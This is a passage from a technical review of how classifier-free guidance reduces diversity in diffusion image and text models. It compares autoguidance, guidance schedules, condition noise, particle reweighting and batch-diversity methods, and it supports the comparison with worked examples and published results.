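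Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, work out exactly what CFG does in a masked diffusion model, which fills in blank tokens step by step, when there is only one token to fill. The result follows the tilted distribution, but guidance also changes how soon the model fills the blank. The speed depends on

Z = Σ p^γ · q^(1−γ)

where p and q are a token's probabilities with and without the condition, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose there are two possible words, with probabilities of 90% and 10% given the prompt and 50% each without it. At γ = 3, Z is 2.92. Under a linear schedule, the token should still be blank halfway through sampling with a probability of 50%, but guidance lowers that probability to 0.5^2.92, or 13%.

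In a longer text, the model would then fill many tokens in the same few steps. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) notes that common guidance methods for these models treat changes to different tokens as independent, which keeps the calculation manageable but ignores how tokens depend on each other. Tokens filled in at the same time may come from different modes, such as "New" from "New York" and "Angeles" from "Los Angeles". Some apparent mode loss in these models may therefore come from damaged outputs that would otherwise have belonged to a mode.

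Rojas and colleagues correct the speed by normalising the guided probabilities before they set the rate, a one-line code change. On ImageNet, with a masked model that generates images as tokens, the correction raised precision at moderate weights while recall stayed close to its unguided level. Precision fell under two earlier guidance methods, and all three methods became worse at high weights. The correction doesn't change the tilted distribution, which still concentrates on one cluster as the weight grows in a two-token example with four clusters. In their text experiment, with the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, accuracy on mathematics problems was better with the correction at every weight, but they did not measure variety.

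*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, makes a seemingly opposite claim, that CFG promotes diversity in text because it suppresses generic replies that ignore the prompt. CFG can increase variety across prompts while reducing it within each prompt. Suppose ten prompts share one generic reply, which the model gives half the time, and each prompt also has two specific replies of its own, each given 25% of the time. This example treats each reply as a single choice and uses the average distribution over the ten prompts as the unconditional model. The table shows the results of applying the CFG formula, with every pair of different replies counted as wholly dissimilar.

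| | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the generic reply | 50% | 1% |
| Vendi Score over all ten prompts | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| Vendi Score within one prompt | 2.8 | 2.1 |

With CFG, replies would vary more across different prompts but less across repeated samples from the same prompt. Mode loss concerns variety within a single prompt. If the generic reply was a legitimate answer, CFG has also nearly removed the most common mode.

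### Autoguidance

CFG compares a conditional prediction with a weaker unconditional one, so its effects on image quality and fit to the prompt are hard to separate. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) separate them by giving both predictions the same condition. Their method, autoguidance, replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a smaller or less trained version of the main model. As in CFG, the sampler starts at the weaker prediction and moves past the stronger one.

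This can improve quality if the two models make similar mistakes and the weaker one makes larger ones. Let e be the main model's error at some step and k·e the weaker model's, with k above 1. The guided prediction then has the error

[k − γ(k − 1)] · e

For k = 1.5, the error vanishes at γ = 3. At γ = 5, it is as large as without guidance but in the opposite direction. If the two models' errors point in unrelated directions, guidance adds error instead of cancelling it.

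Autoguidance also differs from CFG in that it would have no effect, at any weight, if its models were perfect. Its two models receive the same condition, so their predictions would be identical. CFG would still sharpen the distribution at any weight above 1, because perfect conditional and unconditional models make different predictions. Autoguidance has no built-in preference for images that are easy to classify, which is a good reason to expect less mode loss.

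Karras and colleagues set record FIDs of 1.01 on 64×64 ImageNet images and 1.25 at 512×512, and say that quality improved without a loss of variation. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) had earlier lowered the 512×512 record from 1.81 to 1.40 by applying guidance only at intermediate noise levels. An FID this low rules out a large overall loss of variety, but a small mode could still be missing.

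Whether autoguidance protects a particular minority mode depends on the share the weaker model gives it. The nominal target is proportional to p^γ · q^(1−γ), where q is now the weaker model's distribution. Suppose the main model correctly gives a mode a 20% share, and the two models differ only in the shares they give to modes. If the weaker model gives the mode 15%, its share of the target rises to 26% at γ = 2. If the weaker model gives it 25%, its share falls to 16%. Weaker models may often underrepresent rare modes, in which case autoguidance would help preserve those modes, but confirming this would require counting the modes in both models' outputs.

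Autoguidance needs a suitable weaker model, and many published generators come without one. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids this problem by running the main model twice at each step, once normally and once with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The method relies on the hypothesis that dropout enlarges the model's errors without changing their direction much. It also requires a network with dropout layers, since otherwise the two predictions would be identical and guidance would have no effect.

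## Changing guidance strength during sampling

A guidance schedule replaces the constant weight γ with one that changes as the noise falls. The stages described earlier suggest that a sample's mode is determined while the image is still very noisy, and that later steps refine the sample within that mode. The same weight can therefore eliminate a whole mode when applied early, but only reduce variety within a mode when applied late.

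Several of the schedules depend on the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise relative to an image at its original scale. In the diffusion notation above, σ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ).

### Guiding only at middle noise levels

The simplest schedule switches guidance on for one stretch of sampling:

γ(σ) = γ if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

Outside this interval the sampler uses the plain conditional prediction, which takes one run of the network per step instead of two.

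Kynkäänniemi and colleagues illustrate the effect on mode loss with a one-dimensional example in which the class has two modes and the predictions are exact. With a constant guidance weight of 6, the sampler drops one mode almost entirely. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restores the mode, while turning it off at low noise levels changes little.

How low the upper limit must be depends on how far apart the modes are. In the earlier example, with 80% of a class at +1, 20% at −1 and all other images at 0, constant guidance at γ = 5 reduced the rare mode's share to about 7%. The table gives numerical solutions for the same deterministic sampler when guidance acts only below a certain noise level.

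| Noise levels guided at γ = 5 | Share of the rare mode |
|---|---|
| All | 7% |
| σ ≤ 2 | 14% |
| σ ≤ 1 | 18% |
| σ ≤ 0.5 | 20% |

The two modes here are 2 apart, and by σ = 0.5 the final mode of nearly every sample is determined. In a real generator, broad layout forms at higher noise than fine detail, so a limit that preserves diversity in layout may be too high to preserve it in detail.

On ImageNet at 512×512, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched over the weight and both limits for the best FID.

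| Model | Best constant γ | FID | Best interval for σ | γ inside it | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 1.4 | 2.23 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 2.1 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.2 | 1.81 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.5 | 3.04 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 2.5 | 2.40 |

EDM2-XXL, the largest of the three, starts at σ = 80 and gets its best score with guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps. All three models can also use a higher weight when guidance is limited to the interval than when it is applied throughout sampling. In a sweep of weights from 1 to 4, the interval improved recall and changed precision little, as expected if early guidance removes legitimate images. But these results are averages over 1,000 classes, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not count modes in real images. Their only direct evidence that the interval recovers lost modes is a one-dimensional example.

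### Choosing the limits and the weight

The two limits can be tuned separately. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend setting σ_lo to zero, finding the best σ_hi, and only then raising σ_lo, because the lower limit has a weak and predictable effect. Both limits should fall on boundaries between steps. The best interval for EDM2-S stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps, so it can be reused with a faster sampler. Tapering the weight at the ends of the interval did not help. Switching guidance on or off one step at a time gave misleading results, because the harm builds up over several consecutive steps.

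For a first pass, they suggest computing FID from 5,000 images instead of 50,000, which leaves only five images per ImageNet class, far too few to detect a missing pose. The best settings also depend on the metric. When they scored EDM2-XXL with the same kind of distance but used features from DINOv2, a newer image network, the best interval shifted upward to σ = 0.60 to 5.00 and the best weight rose to 2.9. Judging by the three-point example, an upper limit three times as high could substantially affect a rare mode, and neither metric can be used to determine which limit is safer.

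A user who cares about minority modes can search in the same order but choose σ_hi by counting the samples in each mode. As in the test procedure described earlier, the user compares each mode's share at γ = 1 with its share under guidance, then lowers σ_hi until the two agree to within sampling error. The user can then choose σ_lo and the weight using FID or human ratings, and count again at the final settings.

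Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tuned guidance by eye for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL. They settled on a weight of 16, applied only at noise levels σ between 0.28 and 5.42. This range covers half of the sampling steps, and limiting guidance to it speeds up sampling by over 20%. Raising the upper limit made compositions simpler and colours oversaturated, while lowering it made scenes cluttered and colours bland.

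### Raising the weight and lowering it again

Jin and colleagues derive a smoother schedule from their three stages. Let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), and let γ̄ be the average weight. Apart from a small rescaling that keeps the average exact, their rule is

γ(t) = 1 + 2(γ̄ − 1) · (1 − |2t − 1|)

For an average guidance weight of γ̄, the weight starts at 1, rises linearly to 2γ̄ − 1 halfway through sampling, and falls back towards 1. If the average is 9, the weight peaks at 17.

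They compared this low-high-low schedule on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with constant guidance, interval guidance, and a bell-shaped schedule that follows the density of a beta distribution. All four had the same average weight, so interval guidance at "weight 9" uses more than 9 inside its interval. Their diversity score is again the average squared distance between images of the same prompt, with features from LPIPS (a network-based measure of visual similarity). Higher is better, although the arrow in one of their tables indicates the opposite. ImageReward is a model trained to predict which images people prefer, and higher scores are again better.

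| Average weight 9, 10 model evaluations | Diversity | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.081 | 0.223 | 38.99 |
| Interval | 1.160 | 0.723 | 28.41 |
| Low-high-low | 1.223 | 0.932 | 30.26 |
| Bell-shaped | 1.242 | 0.790 | 32.18 |

All three schedules beat constant guidance by a wide margin here, but using so few steps with such a high weight damages constant guidance's images unusually badly. With 20 evaluations, the diversity scores were 1.201 for constant guidance, 1.202 for the interval and 1.231 for low-high-low. The interval's advantage had nearly disappeared, and low-high-low's had shrunk from 0.142 to 0.030.

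At an average weight of 3 and 10 evaluations, interval guidance produced less diverse samples than constant guidance (1.013 versus 1.066) and had a lower ImageReward. Low-high-low guidance scored 1.092.

A fairer test compares each method at its own best weight. Constant guidance had its best FID (28.31) and ImageReward (0.894) at weight 3. Low-high-low at weight 5 was better on both, with an FID of 27.72 and an ImageReward of 0.935, and its diversity was 1.158. The schedule therefore seems to improve the trade-off, rather than only compensate for a poorly chosen weight.

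The earlier doubts about this diversity score apply here too. With interval guidance, the score rose from 1.013 to 1.160 as the guidance weight increased from 3 to 9, and colour saturation also rose. Jin and colleagues did not count layouts, poses or any other modes in this comparison.

The three-point example gives a reason to doubt that a low-high-low schedule protects rare modes well. With an average weight of 5 and σ = t/(1 − t), as in Jin and colleagues' theory, the rare mode gets about 8%, hardly more than the 7% under constant guidance. The weight already reaches 4.2 at σ = 4 and 6.3 at σ = 2, before samples have settled into a mode. With the same average weight, but a weight of 1 above σ = 1 and 9 below it, the rare mode gets about 17%. Starting strong guidance later seems to matter more than using a low weight at the very first step.

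When Jin and colleagues moved the peak in guidance weight, the best position depended on the measure. At an average weight of 7, ImageReward was highest (0.940) with the peak at 40% of the steps, compared with 0.752 at 20% and 0.896 at 80%. FID was best with the peak at 80%, where diversity was lowest.

### Weights below 1 near the end

Late guidance spares the choice of mode but narrows the modes themselves. For a class that is a single Gaussian with variance a, among images with overall variance b, a deterministic sampler with exact scores produces the variance

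a · exp( −∫ (γ(v) − 1) · [1/(a + v) − 1/(b + v)] dv )

where v = σ² is the noise variance and the integral covers all noise levels. The bracket is positive if the class is narrower than the whole dataset. A weight above 1 at any noise level therefore shrinks the class, and only a weight below 1 widens it again. The table applies the formula to Bradley and Nakkiran's earlier case, with a = 1 and b = 2.

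| γ while v > 4 | γ while v < 4 | Variance of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

The second row resembles interval guidance. It would do well in the three-point example, but it loses almost two thirds of the variance within the mode.

Ventura and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their own Gaussian models and propose a weight that falls in a straight line with the noise variance:

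γ(v) = 1 + w₀ + m·v, with w₀ between −1 and 0 and m above 0

They call the last part of sampling, where v < −w₀/m, a window of negative guidance. The weight w = γ − 1 is negative there, but γ stays between 0 and 1, so the sampler still uses the condition at less than its normal strength. In their theory, a range of w₀ and m values moves the class mean away from other classes, as users of guidance want, while also increasing the variance. If the window is too wide, the mean also shrinks back.

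On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 prompts and 20 images per prompt, schedules with a window of 50–70% of the steps produced more varied images than the standard schedules while fitting the prompt about as well. Ventura and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the effect rather than a full evaluation. By some of their measures, the images were also more varied than those from unguided conditional sampling. This may not be an improvement, because the extra variety could come from images that fit the prompt poorly.

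The schedule applies the strongest guidance at high noise, where interval guidance is switched off. The two proposals conflict less than they seem, because they address different losses of diversity. Each class in Ventura and colleagues' theory has only one mode, so early guidance has no minority mode to remove. In a class with several modes, a late window can widen the modes that remain, but by then most samples have settled into one. Ventura and colleagues measured variety by the average distance between images, which would rise in either case.

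### Adding noise to the condition

Another approach keeps the guidance weight constant and blurs the condition instead. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, add random noise to the list of numbers that represents the class or prompt, and remove it as sampling proceeds. With t running from 1 to 0, each step works as follows:

1. Compute a(t), which is 0 for t ≥ τ₂, 1 for t ≤ τ₁, and (τ₂ − t)/(τ₂ − τ₁) in between.
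2. Replace the condition y by ŷ = √a(t) · y + s · √(1 − a(t)) · n, where n is fresh Gaussian noise and s sets its strength. Do the same to the empty condition.
3. Usually, rescale ŷ to the mean and standard deviation of y.
4. Take an ordinary CFG step with the two noisy conditions.

For ImageNet at 256×256 and a weight of 5, they used τ₁ = 0.5, τ₂ = 0.9 and s = 0.15. Higher weights need more noise, through a larger s or a smaller τ₁, but too much noise damages the images.

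Sadat and colleagues used DiT-XL/2 to compare this with constant guidance and with a schedule that multiplies the guidance weight by the same a(t). They also scored real photographs from the evaluation set.

| ImageNet 256×256, γ = 5 | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | 20.83 | 0.32 |
| Weight multiplied by a(t) | 18.42 | 0.39 |
| CADS | 9.47 | 0.62 |
| Real photographs | 4.86 | 0.74 |

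CADS recovers most of the missing recall. Precision falls from 0.92 to 0.82, but real photographs score only 0.75, so this is hardly a loss. A classifier recognises the requested class in 96% of the images, down from 98% without CADS. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a guidance weight of 9, recall rises less, from 0.25 to 0.37.

The table is weaker evidence against scheduled weights in general. Multiplying by a(t) starts the total weight at 0, so the condition has no effect at first, whereas interval guidance starts at a weight of 1. The scheduled weight and CADS were also much closer at a weight of 2.5, with recalls of 0.65 and 0.71 respectively.

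Ignoring the condition early can distort the shares of modes in a new way. In the three-point example, using a total weight of 0 above σ = 1 and 1 below it gives the rare mode 26% instead of 20%, because some samples that start out like the other images end up at −1. CADS may have a similar effect, since Sadat and colleagues argue that it also follows the unconditional distribution at first. This distortion would raise recall, or at least not lower it.

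The artificial test by Sadat and colleagues doesn't settle whether CADS restores lost modes. It uses 25 clusters of points, but each cluster is its own class, and the sampler is told which one to draw from. Under strong guidance the points gathered at the cluster centres, and CADS spread them out again, reversing contraction within a mode. On real images, they measured recall and average similarity but did not count modes within a class.

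### Schedules for diffusion language models

The two kinds of diffusion language model seem to need opposite schedules. Buzzard's paraphrasing model refines word embeddings, and there the weight falls with the step number t:

γ(t) = γ · t/T

Near the end of sampling, the predictions with and without the prompt often lie close to the embedding of the same word. The difference between them is then mostly error, which guidance amplifies. Buzzard measured the distance from the predictions to the nearest word embedding. This distance stayed fairly high to the end with a constant guidance weight of 2.5, but became as small as without guidance when the weight fell from 4 during sampling.

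The falling schedule reached a higher peak BLEU than any constant weight, but it was not better at every level of diversity. When the weight falls from 4 to 0, it is below 1 for the last quarter of the schedule, much like Ventura and colleagues' window. The only measure of diversity was self-BLEU over five outputs, which can't show whether a rare phrasing came back.

For masked diffusion models, Rojas and colleagues recommend weak guidance early and strong guidance later. One of their schedules, with t running from 1 (all blank) to 0, is

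γ(t) = min( γ, γ · (1 − t)/(1 − r) )

so the weight climbs from 0 and reaches γ at t = r. They support it with an exact result for texts of two tokens. If the weight is γ₁ for the first fraction f of sampling and γ₂ afterwards, the sampler fills both tokens under γ₁ with probability f², both under γ₂ with probability (1 − f)², and one under each otherwise. In their example with four clusters, the mixed case looked mostly like the distribution for the later weight.

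That will not hold for every text. If the first word filled in is "Angeles", the other has to be "Los", so the early weight alone determines the mode. In longer texts, the model nearly always fills in some token early. With 20 tokens and a linear schedule, it has an 88% chance of filling in at least one during the first tenth of sampling. This is a further reason for a low weight at the start, although a weight of 1 would be more faithful to the prompt than 0.

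Rojas and colleagues tested their schedules on ImageNet, again with a masked image model. Rising schedules improved FID, a gradual rise did better than a sudden one, and falling schedules made FID worse. Their text experiment varied only the constant weight and the normalisation, so it doesn't show how schedules affect text. They also did not count modes in the schedule tests.

### What a schedule could mean in an autoregressive model

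An autoregressive model has no noise level, but the weight could depend on the position i of the token:

γᵢ = 1 for the first k tokens, and γ after that

The opening of a text often fixes its language variety, topic and point of view, and the model can't revise the opening later. Guiding the opening at γ = 1 would leave those choices close to the conditional distribution, and stronger guidance could then keep the rest of the text consistent with the condition.

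In the earlier two-token example, b always led to the wanted attribute and a did so only half the time. Steering at a constant γ = 5 cut the share of texts that begin with a from 33% to 3%. Using a weight of 1 on the first token and 5 on the second restores the share to 33%, and every text still has the attribute. This result relies on a perfect prefix classifier. With a real classifier, or a model that tends to drift from its prompt, the model might produce openings that later guidance can't repair.

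GeDi's length normalisation unintentionally weakens the steering as the text grows, because it lowers the effective exponent. This is the wrong direction for preserving diversity, since the steering is strongest early, when a text commits to a dialect or topic.

None of the six schedule studies above tested guidance weights that vary by token position in an autoregressive model. A useful experiment would compare constant, rising and falling weights, set so that each schedule produces the target attribute equally often, and count how many finished texts belong to each dialect or topic.

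## Restoring minority modes by other means

A fix can make outputs more varied without returning a minority mode to its reference share. Suppose guidance has cut the share of corgis seen from behind from 25% to 5%. Raising that share to 50% would overcorrect, and generating foxes among the corgis would add variety without restoring the pose. Whether a method can restore the reference share depends largely on whether it corrects the classifier, corrects the sampler or only makes outputs differ more from one another.

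### Correcting the classifier

Xu and colleagues blame biased toxicity labels for the harm to African-American English and suggest two remedies. Researchers could change how annotators label text, which costs more, or train classifiers with methods that discount misleading cues in the existing labels. Xu and colleagues tested neither remedy, and they call the best of these debiasing methods "still far from perfect". *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, which they cite, found that relabelling the data worked better than debiasing a classifier trained on the biased labels. Neither study measured how often a steered language model used the dialect afterwards, so the gain in dialect coverage is unknown.

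The best measured gain comes from image models, where Kim and colleagues trained a guiding classifier to score men and women alike. The gender mix then shifted far less as the guidance weight rose. Kawar and colleagues instead used a classifier that resists adversarial attacks, and it preserved little extra recall.

Partially correcting the classifier's error has a limited effect because a high guidance weight amplifies the remaining error. In the earlier calculation from Perspective's scores, African-American English had an average probability of 0.64 of being nontoxic, compared with 0.74 for White-aligned English, and its share fell from 20% to 5.5% at γ = 10. Raising 0.64 to 0.69 halves the error but raises the share only to 11%. To keep the dialect's share at 18% or more, its average score would have to be at least 0.73.

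A classifier can be calibrated overall and still underestimate how often a minority group's outputs satisfy the condition. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the outputs scored at 0.7 satisfy the condition. Suppose three quarters of those outputs come from a majority group, in which 65% satisfy it, and one quarter from a minority group, in which 85% do. The overall figure is 70%, but the score is 15 percentage points too low for the minority. A single correction curve cannot fix this, because the two groups have the same score but need different corrections.

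Comparing scores with human labels by subgroup, as described earlier, reveals the error, but correcting it requires a separate curve for each subgroup. Applying these curves during sampling also requires identifying the subgroup from a noisy image or unfinished text. If the program can't do this reliably, retraining the classifier on better labels is safer.

### Reweighting and resampling partial outputs

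Sequential Monte Carlo addresses the sampler's errors. It runs many partial samples, known as particles, side by side and keeps a weight for each one, which records how far the guided steps have departed from the intended distribution:

1. Start N particles with equal weights.
2. Advance every particle by one guided step.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by a correction factor for that step.
4. If the weights have become very uneven, draw N new particles from the current ones with probabilities proportional to their weights. This copies some particles and drops others. Then make the weights equal again.
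5. At the end, choose among the finished outputs in proportion to their weights.

For a language model steered token by token, the correction factor uses numbers that the program already has. Let cᵢ be the prefix classifier's probability after token i. The steered sampler reweights every candidate token by cᵢ^γ and divides by the total, which is

Zᵢ = Σ P(token | prefix) · c(prefix + token)^γ

Ordinary steering then discards Zᵢ, whereas sequential Monte Carlo multiplies the particle's weight by Zᵢ / cᵢ₋₁^γ. This factor is the inverse of the distortion derived earlier for token-by-token steering, so with enough particles the finished texts follow the tilted distribution.

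This repairs some of the earlier two-token examples but not others. In one example, texts that begin with *a* make up 33% of the true conditional distribution, but steering at γ = 5 cuts them to 3%. At the second token, the factor is 0.5 / 0.5⁵ = 16 for particles that began with *a* and 1 for those that began with *b*. Weighting the particles by these factors brings the share of *a* back to 33%.

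In the other example, steering at γ = 2 happened to leave b at its reference share of 50%. The factors here are 2 for a and 1 for b, so correcting the sampler lowers b to 33%, its share in the tilted distribution. The correction makes the diversity loss worse because even a perfect sampler reproduces the oversharp target when γ is above 1. In the two-subgroup example, a perfect sampler would leave subgroup B with 3.8% of the outputs at γ = 5.

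The number of particles also matters, because reweighting can't bring back a mode that no particle has entered. At γ = 5 in the first example, only 3% of particles begin with a. The chance that none does is 37% with 32 particles and almost 5% with 100. Weaker guidance on the early tokens would put more particles into such modes, and the weights could then account for the difference.

#### Feynman-Kac correction in diffusion models

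Feynman-Kac correction, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to diffusion. With exact scores, the logarithm of a particle's weight grows at each step of length Δt by

½ γ(γ − 1) · g² · ‖∇ log p(y | xₜ)‖² · Δt

where g sets the amount of noise. This is the penalty in Jiang and Ma's formula with the opposite sign, so it cancels the sampler's bias against images whose paths crossed steep parts of the classifier.

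Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, used this correction to design small molecules meant to bind to two proteins. They scored binding with docking software and generated 32 molecules in each of eight runs.

| Request | Correction | Combined binding score (higher is better) | Diversity | Valid and unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
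| Bind both proteins | No | 73.2 | 0.89 | 98% |
| Bind both proteins | Yes | 80.9 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Bind either protein | No | 73.9 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Bind either protein | Yes | 73.5 | 0.69 | 84% |

Diversity fell in both cases, and the molecules bound no better to either protein. Part of the fall could be legitimate, since a sharper target has less variety than the output of a sampler that misses it. Resampling also copies particles, and copies made late in sampling have little time to diverge, which would explain why fewer molecules were unique. Nobody counted families of molecules, so the result can't show whether any family moved closer to its proper share.

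The compute used per image depends on how many of the N particles the user keeps. Producing a single image still requires running all N. A user who wants N images can keep the whole set with little extra compute, but some of the images may share ancestors, in which case they contain less information about a mode's share than N independent images would.

### Variety within a batch

Several recent methods leave the classifier and the target unchanged and make the outputs within a batch differ more from each other. They can restore a missing mode, but making every batch varied conflicts with reproducing the reference shares. If a mode has a share of 5%, a faithful generator omits it from 66% of batches of eight. A method that includes the mode in every such batch has raised its share to at least 12.5%.

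#### Different starting noise

Li and colleagues change only the noise from which sampling starts. For starting noise x, let U(x) be the distance between the first predictions with and without the prompt, which they had linked to less varied images. Their method, DivIn, replaces the usual Gaussian noise with a distribution proportional to

exp( −½‖x‖² − τ · U(x) )

where τ sets how strongly the method avoids noise with a large U. To sample from it approximately, the program draws ordinary noise and applies

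x ← x − η · [x + τ ∇U(x)] + √(2η) · ξ

where η is a step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The term −ηx and the fresh noise together keep x close to a normal draw. When Li and colleagues left out the fresh noise, recall fell from 0.569 to 0.541.

The method uses a single update by default. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageNet class names as prompts, this raised recall from 0.503 to 0.569 and the Vendi Score from 4.27 to 4.69, while precision dropped only from 0.833 to 0.825. Generating an image took 0.779 seconds instead of 0.754, about 3% longer. Compared with ordinary sampling, ten updates raised recall to 0.609 but took 44% longer and made FID slightly worse.

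Coverage barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.597. Recall can rise merely because generated images are more spread out, so the flat coverage is a reason to doubt that the method reached many new kinds of real image. Li and colleagues also note that the method under-samples the dominant mode. For the prompt "Van Gogh painting", it produced fewer copies of *The Starry Night*. The lower share may well be more accurate, given how many other pictures Van Gogh painted, but nothing in the method keeps it from falling too low.

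Even with a perfect model, the new noise would generally give the wrong distribution at γ = 1, where ordinary Gaussian noise gives the right one. DivIn can also push samples in the wrong direction. In the three-point example, the rare mode is at −1 and all other images are at 0. At a high noise variance v, the slope of each prediction is the variance of the corresponding clean images divided by v, so U has a slope of about (0.64 − 0.41)/v. Reducing U therefore moves the starting noise towards −1, which helps the rare mode. If the other images are at +2 instead, guidance already pulls samples towards the rare side. The slope of U is still positive, at about (0.81 − 0.64)/v, so DivIn adds to that pull.

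#### Maximising a determinant

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, optimise the starting noise of a whole batch together. Their method, DetNO, makes a one-step prediction of each clean image, reduces it to a coarse, normalised version z, and fills a matrix S with the similarities

Sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

It then takes a few gradient steps on the noise to reduce

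−log det(S + εI) + λ · Σ (squared distance of each prediction from its starting point)

The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable. For two images with similarity s, the determinant of S is 1 − s², which is zero for identical images and one for completely dissimilar ones. For larger batches, the determinant is also zero when one image's representation is a combination of several others', even if no two images are alike. The second term keeps the predictions from moving so far that the images break down. Without it, some outputs turned into cartoons or had corrupted colours.

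Lee and colleagues tested DetNO on points arranged in two rings, with 80% of the data in eight inner clusters and 20% in eight outer ones. CFG missed the outer ring, while DetNO reached all 16 clusters. This is good evidence that DetNO can restore missing modes, but they don't report the share of samples in each ring, and the determinant favours equal shares. Suppose a batch of ten images shows two poses, with a similarity of 0.9 within a pose and zero across poses. The determinant is about 1.5 times as large for a split of five and five as for one of eight and two, so DetNO would favour the even split when the reference is 80% and 20%.

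On Stable Diffusion 1.5, recall rose from 0.606 to 0.681 while coverage fell from 0.363 to 0.357. The determinant seems to matter less than pushing images apart in general. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a plain sum of pairwise similarities, the Vendi Score for a batch of five was 4.801 instead of 4.802. They expect a larger difference in larger batches, where more images can be redundant in combination.

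They also trained image classifiers on a mix of real and generated photographs. With one real photograph and 16 generated images for each of 200 bird species, accuracy was 26.3% using DetNO and 24.6% using ordinary sampling. With eight real photographs per species, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The extra variety evidently helps when data are scarce. But training data need not match the true proportions to be useful, and an equal mix of poses might train a classifier better than a mix that does match them.

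#### Pushing internal features apart

Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, work inside the network. They study flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that learn a velocity from noise to image, and they mostly use FLUX.1. The network consists of 57 blocks in a row. During the first fifth of the sampling time, their program takes the second block's features for every image in the batch and reduces

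log of the average over image pairs of exp( similarity / temperature )

by 30 small gradient steps. Since the most similar pairs dominate the average, they move apart most. The program then passes the changed features through the same block again, which pulls them back towards values that the network normally produces, and blends the two versions. Because the gradient never passes through the rest of the network, the method is cheap.

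The table compares the three image methods. Higher is better for both the Vendi Score and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. The Vendi Scores can't be compared between rows because the batch sizes differ.

| Method | Model and batch size | Vendi Score | CLIPScore | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivIn | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 images | 1.80 → 1.86 | 34.04 → 34.01 | About 3%, measured on version 1.4 |
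| DetNO | Stable Diffusion 3, 5 images | 4.25 → 4.40 | 31.88 → 31.86 | 9% |
| Feature self-guidance | FLUX.1, 8 images | 2.77 → 3.57 | 32.43 → 32.05 | 7% |

Bhat and colleagues achieved the largest gain relative to its starting point. An alternative that selects a good and varied set of eight from 128 generated candidates scored about the same, 3.61, but took 4.55 seconds per image instead of 1.70. Feature self-guidance also lowered PickScore, a prediction of which images people prefer, from 23.4 to 22.9.

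In a user study, 15 volunteers judged 20 comparison pairs. They clearly preferred the new method's batches for diversity over those from ordinary CFG, interval guidance and candidate selection, and rated quality and fit to the prompt as competitive. The study is small, and it did not measure whether each mode appears at its correct frequency, which is what matters for mode loss. People may reasonably call a batch of eight images diverse when four of them show a mode that should appear only 5% of the time.

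Two other results from the same tests show why a higher diversity score is not enough. CADS, which adds noise to the condition, reached a Vendi Score of 7.31 out of 8, but its CLIPScore dropped from 32.4 to 18.1 because the images did not match the prompt. Feature self-guidance also raised the Vendi Score from 2.14 to 2.73 on a version of FLUX.2 that samples in four steps without guidance, so it adds variety whether or not guidance is used during sampling. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their method can inherit the base model's biases, and it can't work on images generated one at a time.

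### Entropy-based guidance for diffusion language models

*Exploring More to Solve More* applies a similar repulsion to text, but between the tokens of a single output. Its method, SAKE, represents each token i by a vector hᵢ and computes a push

gᵢ = (2/σ²) · Σ (closeness in the text)² · (similarity in meaning)² · (hᵢ − hⱼ)

where the sum covers every other token j. It then adds to each candidate's logit a multiple of the product of gᵢ and the candidate's own vector. Words that would repeat the meaning of nearby words become less likely. If the text is already varied, the push is weak and the model's own preferences decide.

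In one example, the diffusion language model LLaDA was asked to write five creative prompts for pictures of a dog. Without SAKE, all five ended with a blue sky in the background, while with it, the five dogs were of different breeds in different places. This example shows variety within one text. A model could write the same five varied prompts every time, in which case SAKE would have restored no diversity across samples.

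The coding results are better evidence of variety across samples. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 41.1% to 55.8%, or about 24 more tasks. The share solved in one attempt, which is the average share of correct attempts, fell slightly from 32.9% to 32.0%. The model was therefore correct about as often as before, but its successes were spread over more tasks. Automatic tests checked the programs, so outputs that were different but wrong can't explain the gain.

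However, the model had been sampling at a low temperature of 0.2. Raising the temperature to 0.7 without SAKE solved about as many tasks in 32 attempts, so SAKE may mostly have offset the low temperature. SAKE also has no reference distribution, so it makes repetition less likely even where repetition belongs, as in a song with a refrain. It slowed generation by only 7%, from 47.4 to 44.1 tokens per second, while CFG slowed it to 31.8.

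### Guidance towards rare images

Classifier guidance can also produce minority modes on purpose. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) trains a classifier to recognise how unusual an image is and then guides the generator with it.

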